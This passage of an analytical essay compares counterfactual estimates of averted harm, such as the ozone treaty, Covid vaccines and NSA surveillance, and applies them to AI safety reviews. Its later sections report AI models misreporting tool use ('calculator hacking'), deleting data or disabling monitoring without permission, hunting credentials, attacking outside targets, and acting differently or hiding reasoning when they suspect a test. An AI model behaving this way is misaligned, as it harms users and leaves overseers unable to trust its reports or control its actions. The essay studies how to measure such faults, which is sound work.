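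A decade later, *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* (McKenzie, Bernhard and colleagues, 2019) checked the forecasts against UV readings from 17 sites. The models predicted that without the treaty, UV at most inhabited latitudes would have risen by 10% to 20% since the early 1990s. Measured levels had hardly changed, which matched the predictions for a world that complied with the treaty. The evidence was clearest in the southern hemisphere and the Arctic. At northern mid-latitudes, changes in cloud and pollution made the results less clear, and summer UV rose at one Austrian mountain station.

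These readings can't confirm the forecast for a world without the treaty, because nobody can observe that world. But if UV had risen by 20% despite the treaty, the claim that the treaty prevented such a rise would have been hard to defend.

The counterfactual's weakest assumption is that governments would not have acted without the treaty. The United States had already banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, and governments would surely have done something before two-thirds of the ozone disappeared. The figure for 2065 therefore estimates the danger of never regulating CFCs, and probably overstates the effect of the treaty itself.

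Estimating health effects adds further uncertain steps. *Skin Cancer Risks Avoided by the Montreal Protocol* (van Dijk, Slaper and colleagues, 2013) compares an atmosphere with about as much chlorine as in 2000 with one containing the amount expected by 2030 without the treaty. It converts the difference in ozone into a difference in UV, and that into skin cancer cases, allowing for age and skin colour. It concludes that the treaty would prevent two million cases a year by 2030, or 14% of the cases that would otherwise occur.

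The relationship between UV and cancer is much less certain than the chemistry. Earlier work had found that this uncertainty could make such estimates wrong by a factof ten in either direction, so the estimate of two million could be anywhere from 200,000 to 20 million. Cancer also develops decades after exposure, and van Dijk and colleagues compared two fixed atmospheres instead of letting the damage build up. Two million is therefore probably closer to what 2030 chlorine levels would eventually cause each year than to a forecast for 2030 itself. Van Dijk and colleagues also found that an earlier paper had overstated deaths in Australia and New Zealand by a factor of 100.

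Over a longer time horizon, the US Environmental Protection Agency's model estimates that 443 million skin cancers are avoided among people born in the United States between 1890 and 2100, according to *Estimation of skin and ocular damage avoided in the United States*. This assumes, as *The effects of exposure to solar radiation on human health* points out, that people's habits in the sun will not change. That is a strong assumption for people born as late as 2100.

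### Covid vaccines

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated how many lives vaccines saved between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021. They modelled the spread of the virus in 185 countries and territories, fitted the model to the deaths that had occurred, and then ran it again without vaccines.

The researchers first matched the model to officially reported Covid deaths and estimated that vaccines had averted 14.4 million deaths. Many countries missed a large share of their Covid deaths, so the researchers also matched the model to excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number for the time of year. This raised the estimate to 19.8 million, the difference between 31.4 million deaths without vaccines and 11.6 million with them.

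The 95% intervals were 13.7 million to 15.9 million for the first estimate and 19.1 million to 20.4 million for the second. The intervals don't overlap, because neither includes uncertainty about which death count to use.

Three years later, Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025) reached a far lower number in *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved*. Roughly speaking, they estimated how many vaccinated people had caught the virus, then multiplied by the share who would have died without a vaccine and by the share of those deaths that vaccination prevents. They did not simulate the spread of the virus. Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024* gives their range as 1.4 million to 4 million deaths averted.

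The two estimates differ even more when compared over similar periods. Ioannidis and colleagues estimated deaths averted up to October 2024 and attributed 57% of them to the period after Omicron appeared in late 2021. That leaves about 1.1 million averted deaths for the earlier period, which roughly matches the year that Watson and colleagues studied. The gap is therefore about 13-fold to 18-fold, compared with sixfold to eightfold for the headline figures.

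Much of the gap depends on how deadly the virus was and how far it would have spread. A total of 31.4 million deaths is about 0.4% of the world's population. If the virus killed 0.5% of the people it infected, about 80% of the world would have had to catch it within a year to produce that many deaths. If it killed 0.2%, everyone would have had to catch it twice. Ioannidis had earlier estimated a global fatality rate of about 0.15% of those infected, which is lower than many epidemiologists accept.

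Vaccines also protect unvaccinated people by slowing the spread of the virus and keeping hospital beds free. Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines averted 19.8 million deaths, 4.3 million of them through these indirect effects. Excluding those effects would still leave 15.5 million.

Watson and colleagues' model also assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines. But frightened people would have stayed at home and some governments would have brought back lockdowns. These responses would have prevented some of the deaths but caused other harms, so Watson and colleagues' figure is probably too high. The lower figure is probably too low, because a method that starts from the infections that occurred can miss the extra ones that would have occurred without vaccines.

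Neither team doubts that vaccines saved millions of lives. The best evidence that they work comes from trials with a comparison group. Pfizer, for example, randomly assigned about 43,000 people to get the vaccine or a placebo. Eight people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group then fell ill with Covid, a difference researchers could count directly. The two teams' disagreement began when they extended that result to the whole world.

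### Hospital pharmacists

In many hospitals, pharmacists check prescriptions and ask doctors to correct mistakes before they hurt anyone. *Cost-outcome description of clinical pharmacist interventions in a university teaching hospital* (Gallagher, Byrne and colleagues, 2014) estimated how much a year of this work had saved an Irish hospital.

They scored each catch on the probability that the patient would have been harmed without it, then multiplied the score by €1,057, the average cost of an adverse drug event (harm to a patient from medication).

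| Chance of harm | Score | Example | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | The pharmacist suggests a similar drug only because it is cheaper | €0 |
| Very low | 0.01 | The hospital chart omits a drug the patient regularly takes for their bones | €10.57 |
| Low | 0.1 | The doctor prescribes an antibiotic twice a day instead of three times | €105.70 |
| Medium | 0.4 | The doctor doesn't reduce a diabetes drug for a patient with poor kidney function | €422.80 |
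| High | 0.6 | An error more likely than not to cause harm | €634.20 |

The pharmacists made 4,257 catches that year, which saved an estimated €708,221. Their time cost €81,942, so each euro spent on it saved about €8.60. The saving is equivalent to preventing 670 adverse events, so the average catch had about a 16% chance of preventing one.

Many researchers leave out the probability that an error would have harmed the patient. *Methods used to attribute costs avoided from pharmacist interventions* (2021) reviewed 39 studies and found that only 18 mentioned assigning this probability. The rest in effect assumed that every error would have caused harm. On that assumption, the Irish pharmacists would have saved €4.5 million, more than six times the estimate that accounts for the probability of harm. Only one of the 39 studies combined a probability with the cost of the specific harm, and the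 reviewers concluded that the published savings were probably inflated.

Another criticism is that pharmacists usually score their own profession's work. In the Irish study, the lead author assigned the scores. Suppose a pharmacist makes 100 catches and scores 30 of them as no risk, 40 as very low, 20 as low, 8 as medium and 2 as high. These add up to 6.8 adverse events averted. If the scorer moves four catches from low to medium, the total rises to 8, or 18% more. Nobody can prove those four scores wrong, because the doctor corrected the prescriptions and the patients were fine.

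A hospital can reduce this problem by asking other people to score the errors. In *Cost implications of and potential adverse events prevented by interventions*, a study of a surgical intensive care unit, two pharmacists who had not caught the errors independently judged how likely each one was to cause harm. But people with the same training may still overestimate the same risks.

A randomised trial avoids the scoring because researchers can count the harm in each group and compare. EBSCO's *Partnering With Pharmacists* describes one in France, in which 345 adults who had visited an emergency department with a medication problem got either a pharmacist-led follow-up programme or usual care. The programme reduced both costs and repeat problems, though it was a different service from checking prescriptions.

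Checking prescriptions is the closest parallel to a safety review of an AI model before release. In both, a reviewer finds a particular fault, somebody corrects it, and nobody sees what the original would have done. Each caught error is assigned a probability of harm, as with the NRC's scores for nuclear precursors. A hospital can look up how often a given drug error injures patients, but an AI reviewer who finds a new kind of fault has no such record.

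### Medicare's Fraud Prevention System

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, has used software called the Fraud Prevention System since 2011 to look for suspicious claims from doctors and other providers. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, had to report to Congress how much money the software saved. A 2010 law also required the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) to certify the savings, according to its report *The Fraud Prevention System Identified Millions in Medicare Savings*.

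After the first year, CMS promised in *Fraud Prevention System* (2012) to improve how it estimated future savings. For the next two years, HHS OIG certified both the savings the system had identified and an adjusted figure for the money Medicare could reasonably expect to recover or avoid paying.

| Year of operation | Identified savings | Adjusted savings | Adjusted return per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
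| Second | $210.7 million | $54.2 million | $1.34 |
| Third | $454 million | $133 million | $2.84 |

In the third year, adjusted savings were 29% of identified savings. Health Data Management's *Updated Procedures Needed for Medicare Fraud Prevention System* reports that CMS had advertised a return of 10 to 1.

The biggest reductions applied to money Medicare had already paid out. When investigators decide that Medicare has overpaid a clinic by $1 million, or refer the clinic to the police, they have identified $1 million of savings. But the clinic may have closed, spent the money or gone bankrupt, or it may win an appeal. HHS OIG's *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Its Processes* reports that adjusted savings were about 10% of identified savings for these two kinds of case. Medicare keeps far more of the money when it stops a payment before making it.

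Investigators might have caught the same clinic without the software, perhaps after a tip from an employee, and an estimate of how much Medicare will recover doesn't account for that possibility. If they would have, the software's only contribution was catching the clinic sooner. Even the adjusted savings may therefore overstate what the software added.

HHS OIG's headline figures now have a similar problem. The Jerusalem Post reports that since early 2025 the office has published a "total monetary impact" that combines projected savings with money that providers have agreed or been told to repay. The figure fell from $16.61 billion to $2.43 billion, then rose to $5.56 billion, and the office warns in its glossary that it doesn't represent actual collections.

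### The 54 plots

In June 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, Keith Alexander, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), told Congress that the agency's programmes had helped to disrupt 54 terrorist plots and similar activities. Supporters often repeated the number as though surveillance had stopped 54 attacks.

The 54 cases came from two programmes. One collected the communications of foreigners abroad. The other collected bulk records of Americans' phone calls, including the numbers and times but not what people said. The government said the phone-records programme played a part in only about a dozen of the cases. Some of the 54 involved people sending money or other support to terrorists rather than planning attacks.

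The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent executive-branch agency, examined the telephone-records programme with access to classified documents and briefings. Its chairman presented the Board's report to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014). The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". It also knew of no case in which the programme had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack.

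For each case, the Board asked what investigators already knew and what they could have learned in other ways. The programme had mostly provided extra leads about people already under suspicion, and these largely duplicated the FBI's own work. In seven years it had arguably helped to identify only one unknown terrorism suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Techdirt's *Civil Liberties Board Completely Destroys Arguments* (2014) quotes the Board's summary at length.

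Two of the Board's five members disagreed with parts of the report and thought the majority had defined the programme's value too narrowly. When a plot emerged overseas, for example, officials could use the records to check quickly whether anyone in the United States was involved. That is a real benefit, though different from foiling a plot. The Board was much more favourable about the programme that targeted foreigners, so its findings don't discredit all 54 cases.

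Congress replaced bulk collection in 2015 with a narrower programme, which the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board also later reviewed. The narrower programme cost about $100 million over four years. The NSA wrote 15 intelligence reports based on the programme's records. Only two contained information the FBI did not already have, and one of those led to an investigation.

### Why some estimates held up

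| Case | Known mechanism | Comparison | Allowance for what others would have done | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes, from laboratory chemistry | UV readings against forecasts with and without the treaty | None | Other models, and instruments at 17 sites |
| Covid vaccines | Yes | Randomised trials | None for extra precautions in Watson's model | A rival team, with a far lower figure |
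| Pharmacists | Yes, for most errors | Rare | Only if the scorer considers it | Rare |
| Medicare fraud | Yes, stopped or recovered payments | None | Unclear | Inspector general |
| Telephone records | Not demonstrated | None | The Board added it, and little benefit remained | The Board, with classified access |

When the mechanism is known, an analyst can change one input and calculate the result. Nobody knows how the number of phone records collected affects the number of plots foiled, so officials could only list cases, and the list was no more reliable than their judgement of what would otherwise have happened in each one.

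With a comparison group, researchers can count the harm that occurs without an intervention instead of judging how much would have occurred. This is most useful when harm is common enough to appear in both groups. Researchers could test a vaccine this way on 43,000 people, but they could never test a counterterrorism programme this way because attacks are too rare.

Accounting for what others would have caught made the largest difference to the surveillance claim. Some estimates of deaths from drug lag had similarly left out the other treatments patients already had. The correction can matter as much in a hospital. If a pharmacist catches 100 errors that would each have hurt someone if the drug had been given, but nurses would have caught 40 of them first, the pharmacist has prevented 60 injuries.

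Outside checks worked when the checkers could examine individual cases. HHS OIG could see Medicare's records, and the Board could see classified files. The public heard about the 54 plots in June 2013 but could see neither the cases nor the reasoning, and had to wait seven months for the Board's report.

The estimates that held up did so because a large benefit remains even under much less favourable assumptions, not necessarily because they are precise. A tenth of van Dijk's estimate is still 200,000 skin cancers prevented a year, and the lowest vaccine estimate is 1.4 million lives saved. Medicare's software returned $2.84 for every dollar spent, even after the inspector general removed 71% of the savings. The Irish pharmacists' scores could fall by 88% before their work stopped paying for itself, although someone other than a pharmacist should probably check the scores. The telephone-records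 programme had almost no remaining benefit once the Board accounted for what the FBI already knew.

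## How can an AI safety team estimate what its review averted?

The Irish hospital pharmacists gave each error they caught a probability of harm. An AI safety team can estimate its own effect in a similar way, but it has no long record of similar faults to draw on. To say that a review averted harm, the team has to make five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The review found a fault in the model.
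2. The developer fixed it.
3. Without the fix, the fault would have occurred at a stated rate in real use.
4. Those faults would have done a stated amount of harm.
5. Nobody else would have caught the fault in time.

Put together, the claims give

averted harm = N × (r₀ − r₁) × s × L × c,

where N is the number of sessions, r₀ and r₁ are the fault's rates before and after the fix, s is the share of faults that cause a loss, L is the average loss, and c is the share of faults that would have happened before somebody else put a stop to them.

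Suppose an office assistant deletes files its user wanted to keep in 1 of every 20,000 sessions, and a fix cuts the rate to 1 in 200,000. Over six months and 60 million sessions, the fix reduces the number of these deletions from 3,000 to 300, so it averts 2,700. Most users have a backup, but 2% of the deletions cause a loss of $5,000 each. The fix therefore averts 54 losses, or $270,000.

This assumes that nobody would have noticed the problem for six months. If users had complained and the company had fixed the problem ten days after release, the review would have averted only the faults from those ten days, about 150, worth about $15,000. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update four days after the rollout started, so ten days is realistic for a problem that users can see. A problem that leaks data without users noticing might last much longer.

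### Checking the fix

A record of the model misbehaving, with instructions for reproducing it, proves that the fault existed. Proving that the fix worked is harder, because a fix may remove the fault from only the cases that testers tried.

Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had an AI model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make the new versions more likely to get a harmful answer. They estimated that Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, would answer one question about spreading xenophobia harmfully roughly once in a million attempts, but would do so 19% of the time for the worst of the 25 rewordings. Most rewordings have a smaller effect, but a team that tested only the original question would have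 thought the model almost perfectly safe.

The team should therefore measure r₁ on wordings and tasks that nobody used while making the fix.

### Replaying real conversations

A company can estimate how often a fault would occur in use by testing the unreleased model on conversations that people have already had with its predecessor. OpenAI researchers wrote about this approach in December 2025, calling it "production evaluations". *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports a later test on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The procedure has five steps.

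1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated search looks through the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. AI graders count the known kinds, and the researchers use those rates as their forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders count the same kinds of misbehaviour in real use.

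A safety team could use this method to estimate averted faults by replaying the same conversations with the model from before the fix and the model from after it. If the hypothetical company replayed 1 million sessions with each version, it would expect about 50 faults from the earlier version and 5 from the later one. Chance could easily move the difference up or down by a third, so the estimate of 2,700 averted faults becomes a range of about 1,800 to 3,600.

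The replay also has to resemble real use. The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
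| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across the GPT-5 releases. The worst error for GPT-5.4, a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents the result as if it had done a search. The forecast implied that GPT-5.4 would do this 85% less often than the old model, but it did so more than three times as often. A safety team that relied on this forecast would have credited itself with a large reduction in a behavior that had become more common.

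Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the real ChatGPT, such as how web tools behaved. They calculate that if the replay had matched ChatGPT perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. They have since fixed one of the main differences.

The method was better than OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink. Among kinds of harmful content whose rate changed by at least half, the method got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, while the usual tests got 7 right. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 comparisons, the method got 20 right and the usual tests got 16.

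For GPT-5.4, the replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. This is less of a problem for a team estimating averted harm, because a fault that is new to the model has no earlier rate to copy. The audit of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released, although this fault was relatively common and was the only new one the researchers knew of.

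OpenAI says that it can't expect to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The assistant's rate after the fix is at that limit if every session is a single message, and below it if sessions are longer. This uncertainty hardly affects the estimate, which depends much more on the rate before the fix. If the true rate after the fix were zero, the review would have averted 3,000 faults instead of 2,700.

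### Scoring the forecasts

Williams and colleagues could report these errors because they had recorded their forecasts in a public registry. They filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They improved the method after the release and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

After seeing the results, they found two mistakes in the comparison figures, both of which had favoured their method. One was a copying error that gave the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting it turned the replay's small average advantage over the previous model's rates into a small disadvantage. Correcting the other reduced the number of categories in which the replay beat the difficult prompts from eight of nine to six. Readers can see how much these corrections changed only because they had registered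 their forecasts.

A good score does not rule out grading errors. The researchers used the same AI graders before and after the release, so the forecast would look accurate even if the graders missed half the cases of deception both times.

Selective observation is a bigger obstacle. The company never released the faulty version, so nobody can score a forecast of the harm it would have caused. The team has to judge that forecast by its accuracy in other cases. For example, it could separately score its forecasts for minor faults that it found before a release and decided not to fix. If those forecasts are usually within a factor of two, its forecast for a similar fault that it did fix deserves some trust.

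A team tends to fix the faults with the highest estimated rates, and some of those estimates are high by chance. If it adds them up, it will tend to overstate what it averted. It can correct for this by using one sample of conversations to decide which faults to fix and then measuring r₀ on a fresh sample.

### Agents, and models that notice tests

An AI agent's work is harder to replay because the agent edits files and sends requests to other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the company wants to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model imitate those systems' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses, and read-only access to some services. A second model then tried to tell real sessions from imitations. Without these aids, it mistook the imitation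 for the real session 11.6% of the time. With them, it did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had been guessing.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used this method to replay 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission or disabling a monitoring system, in 73 tasks for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 34 for Astra. This is a 53% fall, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. But Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

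Another test showed a much larger reduction. OpenAI put each model in a simulated environment with a message board that encouraged it to misbehave, for instance by disclosing private information. Sol followed the board's instructions in 52% of the runs and Astra in none. A company that relied on this test would claim to have removed the whole problem, while the replay of ordinary work suggests it removed about half. The replay is the better source for r₀ and r₁ because the message board was designed to provoke misbehaviour. However, the replay covers only use by OpenAI's own staff, which may differ from use by customers.

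Both tests may also give misleading results if the model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. In March 2026, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research wrote that such awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

Replayed chats seem to avoid most of the problem of models recognizing tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to pick out tests, it labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the runs from each kind of traditional test. The coding replay was less convincing, with Astra's written reasoning showing awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed such awareness, serious flags still fell by about 57%, so the result doesn't seem to depend on that awareness. But this check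 only catches awareness that a model writes down, and OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its reasoning revealed.

If the faulty model behaves well because its inputs look like a test, the team will underestimate r₀ and therefore the harm it averted. If the fixed model does so, the team will underestimate r₁ and overestimate the effect of the fix.

A model may also behave worse because it thinks its environment isn't real. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra very difficult hacking exercises in a simulation that seemed to have been accidentally left connected to the internet. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute couldn't tell how much this affected its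 behavior. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake, the rate of 60 in 499 would greatly overstate the danger in real use. But the Claude models that broke into real systems earlier in the year had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

### Behaviour too rare to sample

Some behaviour is too rare to appear in a replay but would still occur when millions of people use a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a way to forecast such behaviour from a small sample. A model's answers vary, so a request it refuses today may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers estimate this chance for each request in the sample and look at how it rises among the most dangerous ones.

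Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 gets a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴, and the most dangerous in 1,000 does so 1 time in 1,000, or 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Under the method's main assumption, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The most dangerous request in 10,000 would then get a harmful answer with probability 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 1 time in 180, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 1 time in 50. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten most dangerous requests in the sample.

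Researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for help making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. An error of that size is too large for a useful estimate in dollars, but a developer can still learn from the forecast that a model that passed every test will probably fail somewhere in public use.

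The forecasts assume that people will make the same kinds of requests in deployment as in the sample. This assumption is weakest for deliberate misuse, because attackers adapt to the model. The largest experiments covered only hundreds of thousands of requests, but a popular model may receive billions.

Angell and colleagues found a way to measure the chance of a harmful answer to each request from fewer answers. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, collect answers from the copy, and divide the count for each harmful answer by how many times more likely the copy was than the original to write it. For example, if 50 of the copy's 500 answers are harmful, and the copy was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write each of them, the 50 count as 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives a rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original model. Ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands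 of answers to measure such a rate with any precision.

On five small open models, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce roughly the same estimates. It requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has for its own models. The researchers haven't yet tried it on models that reason before answering or on long conversations.

Not every published probability can go into the formula. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers to prompts assembled mathematically from another model's vocabulary. This lets them compare models on equal terms, but they warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour happens in use. Multiplying such a rate by 60 million real sessions would give a meaningless number of faults.

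### Releasing in stages

A company could check its estimates against real use by giving the fixed version to one randomly chosen group of users and the unfixed version to another. With 400,000 sessions in each group, it would expect about 20 deleted-file faults in the unfixed group and 2 in the fixed group, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

Measuring the losses would take much longer. Only 2% of the faults cost anyone money, so the unfixed version would cause one loss in every million sessions. To see about 20 losses, the company would need 20 million sessions with the unfixed version, a third of all sessions in the six months. It could instead ask the users who had faults what each fault cost them, so that s and L would at least come from a survey rather than a guess.

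Randomised release means knowingly exposing people to a fault. That may be acceptable for clumsy formatting, but not for a model that deletes files or helps with attacks. Randomised release is therefore most useful for faults too mild to justify a hold. A company can use those faults to check how accurate its forecasts are.

A staged release without a comparison group provides weaker evidence. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents and turned the failures into new tests. It found that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour after it resumed use, which suggests that the tests measured behaviour that matters in practice. But OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much harm any one change averted.

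### When other models catch up

A company that withholds a model because of a dangerous ability can watch what happens when a rival's model or a freely downloadable one reaches the same level of ability. The FDA learned what thalidomide would have done in the United States in much the same way, from its effects in countries that sold it. Applying this approach to AI is an inference, not an established method of measuring averted harm.

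Claude Mythos Preview is a natural candidate for such an estimate. When Anthropic restricted it, the essay *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible* asked how long open models would take to match its hacking abilities, as a test of how far behind they were. AISI describes the same gap as "preparation time" for defenders. If attacks increased soon after open models caught up, an analyst could estimate the extra harm per month and multiply it by the number of months Anthropic's restriction had kept the ability from attackers.

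The analyst would have to decide in advance what counts as catching up. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported on two studies suggesting that small open models could already reproduce most of the software-bug analyses Anthropic had showcased. But an attacker also has to turn a bug into a working attack, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* judged Mythos Preview a major advance in this. An analyst who started counting attacks when open models could find the bugs might see no rise and wrongly conclude that Mythos had been harmless.

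A lack of attacks would be hard to interpret. It might mean that the ability was never very dangerous, that defenders had used the extra months to repair their software, or that victims didn't realise AI was involved. If defenders had repaired their software, the hold would have averted a lot of harm, but this method would estimate almost none. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* points out that people also thought open models extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld an earlier GPT model. Those fears look exaggerated in hindsight, but that is weak evidence that fears about a much more capable model are exaggerated too.

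### Break-even analysis for a rare disaster

Suppose that delaying the office assistant's launch for review cost $30 million. The $270,000 in averted losses from deleted files covers less than 1% of this. If the delay was worthwhile, the review must also have guarded against something rarer and much worse.

When US agencies can't estimate a benefit of a rule, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, tells them to ask "how small could the value of the non-quantified benefits be" before the rule's costs exceed its benefits. OMB calls this threshold or break-even analysis. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) quotes the guidance.

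Suppose that the assistant might also help somebody cause a $10 billion disaster, such as a long power cut. The delay pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that disaster by

$30 million / $10 billion = 0.3 percentage points.

Homeland-security officials use this method because they face the same problem. A scorecard by the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, notes that nobody can measure terrorist attacks averted, and that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) instead offered break-even figures for four attack scenarios. The calculation can also give officials a reason to reject a precaution. The Department of Homeland Security's 2010 glossary, as reproduced in the IADC Lexicon, gives the example of a policy that would have had to make an attack 100 times less likely to justify its cost, which officials thought unlikely, so they rejected the policy.

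A break-even figure doesn't show that a precaution reaches it, so the team also has to estimate how much the precaution actually reduces the risk. The Mercatus Center criticised the TSA's analysis of airport body scanners for reading like an attempt to justify a decision the agency had already made, without estimating how much the scanners reduced the chance of a successful attack. An AI company could do the same by announcing that a delay would break even if it cut the risk by "only" 0.3 percentage points and leaving readers to assume that it did. RAND's *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* describes this kind of work for a rule on border documents, combining break-even analysis with a model of terrorism risk.

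For the assistant, the team might break the disaster into three steps.

| Step | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| A capable group attempts the attack with the model | 10% | 10% |
| The model gives them decisive help | 30% | 3% |
| All other defences fail | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of disaster | 0.3% | 0.03% |

The fix lowers the chance of disaster by 0.27 percentage points, which is worth $27 million, slightly less than the delay cost. If the chance of an attempt were 12% instead of 10%, the benefit would be $32.4 million, more than the delay cost. The team can test how often the model gives decisive help, but the chance of an attempt and the chance that other defences fail are mostly judgement. If the first could be anywhere from 5% to 20% and the second anywhere from 3% to 20%, the benefit ranges from about $4 million to $108 million.

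In the central estimate, the disaster therefore counts for about 100 times as much as the deleted files, and experience can't confirm that figure. A company that made 40 such releases without a disaster would learn very little, because that record has an 89% chance if the company never applies the fix and 99% if it always does. It would need thousands of releases to tell the difference, and the models, attackers and defences would all have changed long before then.

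Some people may doubt that such guesses belong in a calculation. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) explains that cost-benefit analysis works well when analysts can estimate the probability of a bad outcome with reasonable confidence, and that specialists disagree about what to do when they can't. Break-even analysis doesn't solve this problem, but it makes disagreements about a model's danger more specific. Instead of arguing about whether a model is "too dangerous", two executives can argue about whether a capable group is more likely to attempt an attack than the team assumed.

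### A model report entry

A safety team should report the deleted files and the disaster separately. If it reported only a total of about $27 million, readers might think the careful measurements of deleted files supported the whole figure. The entry for this hold might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Held, fixed and then released |
| Delay cost | $30 million (range $10 million to $60 million, depending mainly on whether customers waited) |
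| Evidence of the fault and the fix | 50 deleted-file faults in 1 million replayed sessions before the fix, 5 after, on conversations not used to make the fix |
| Faults averted in six months | 1,800 to 3,600 if nobody else had caught the fault, 100 to 200 if the company had fixed it after ten days |
| Routine harm averted | $10,000 to $360,000, if 2% of faults cost $5,000 each |
| Reduction in the chance of a $10 billion disaster | 0.27 percentage points (range 0.04 to 1.08), mostly judgement |
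| Reduction needed to break even | 0.3 percentage points |
| Chance that this hold was needless | 99.7% |
| All holds this year | 8, of which further testing failed to confirm the suspected fault in 2 |
| Forecast to score | 1 deleted-file fault per 200,000 sessions in the first 90 days after release |

The range for routine harm covers sampling error and uncertainty about how soon somebody else would have caught the fault. It doesn't cover errors in the 2% or the $5,000, and if either figure were twice as high, the harm averted would double. The team should say where it got both figures, for example from refunds and support requests after similar faults in earlier models.

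The hold was 99.7% likely to be needless because, before the fix, the assistant had only a 0.3% chance of causing the disaster. Almost every hold aimed at a rare disaster turns out to be needless, including those that are well worth their cost. In the central estimate, this hold's expected benefit is slightly less than its cost, and the team should say so.

The team can use its own probabilities to estimate how many of the year's eight holds were needless. If it thought the eight systems' chances of serious harm added up to 0.2, it should expect about 7.8 of the holds to have been needless. It can count the two unconfirmed faults directly. If both came from the same unreliable test, the team can improve that test and avoid some delays without releasing anything more dangerous.

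## Why should outsiders believe a safety team's figures?

A safety team that estimates the harm it averted is evaluating its own performance. The team chooses the counterfactual, holds the test results and gains from a large figure, which helps it defend its budget and its power to delay launches. In the office-assistant example, the team estimated a 10% chance of an attempted attack, which put the expected benefit of the delay just below its cost. An estimate of 12% would have put the benefit above the cost, and no outsider could have shown that this estimate was dishonest.

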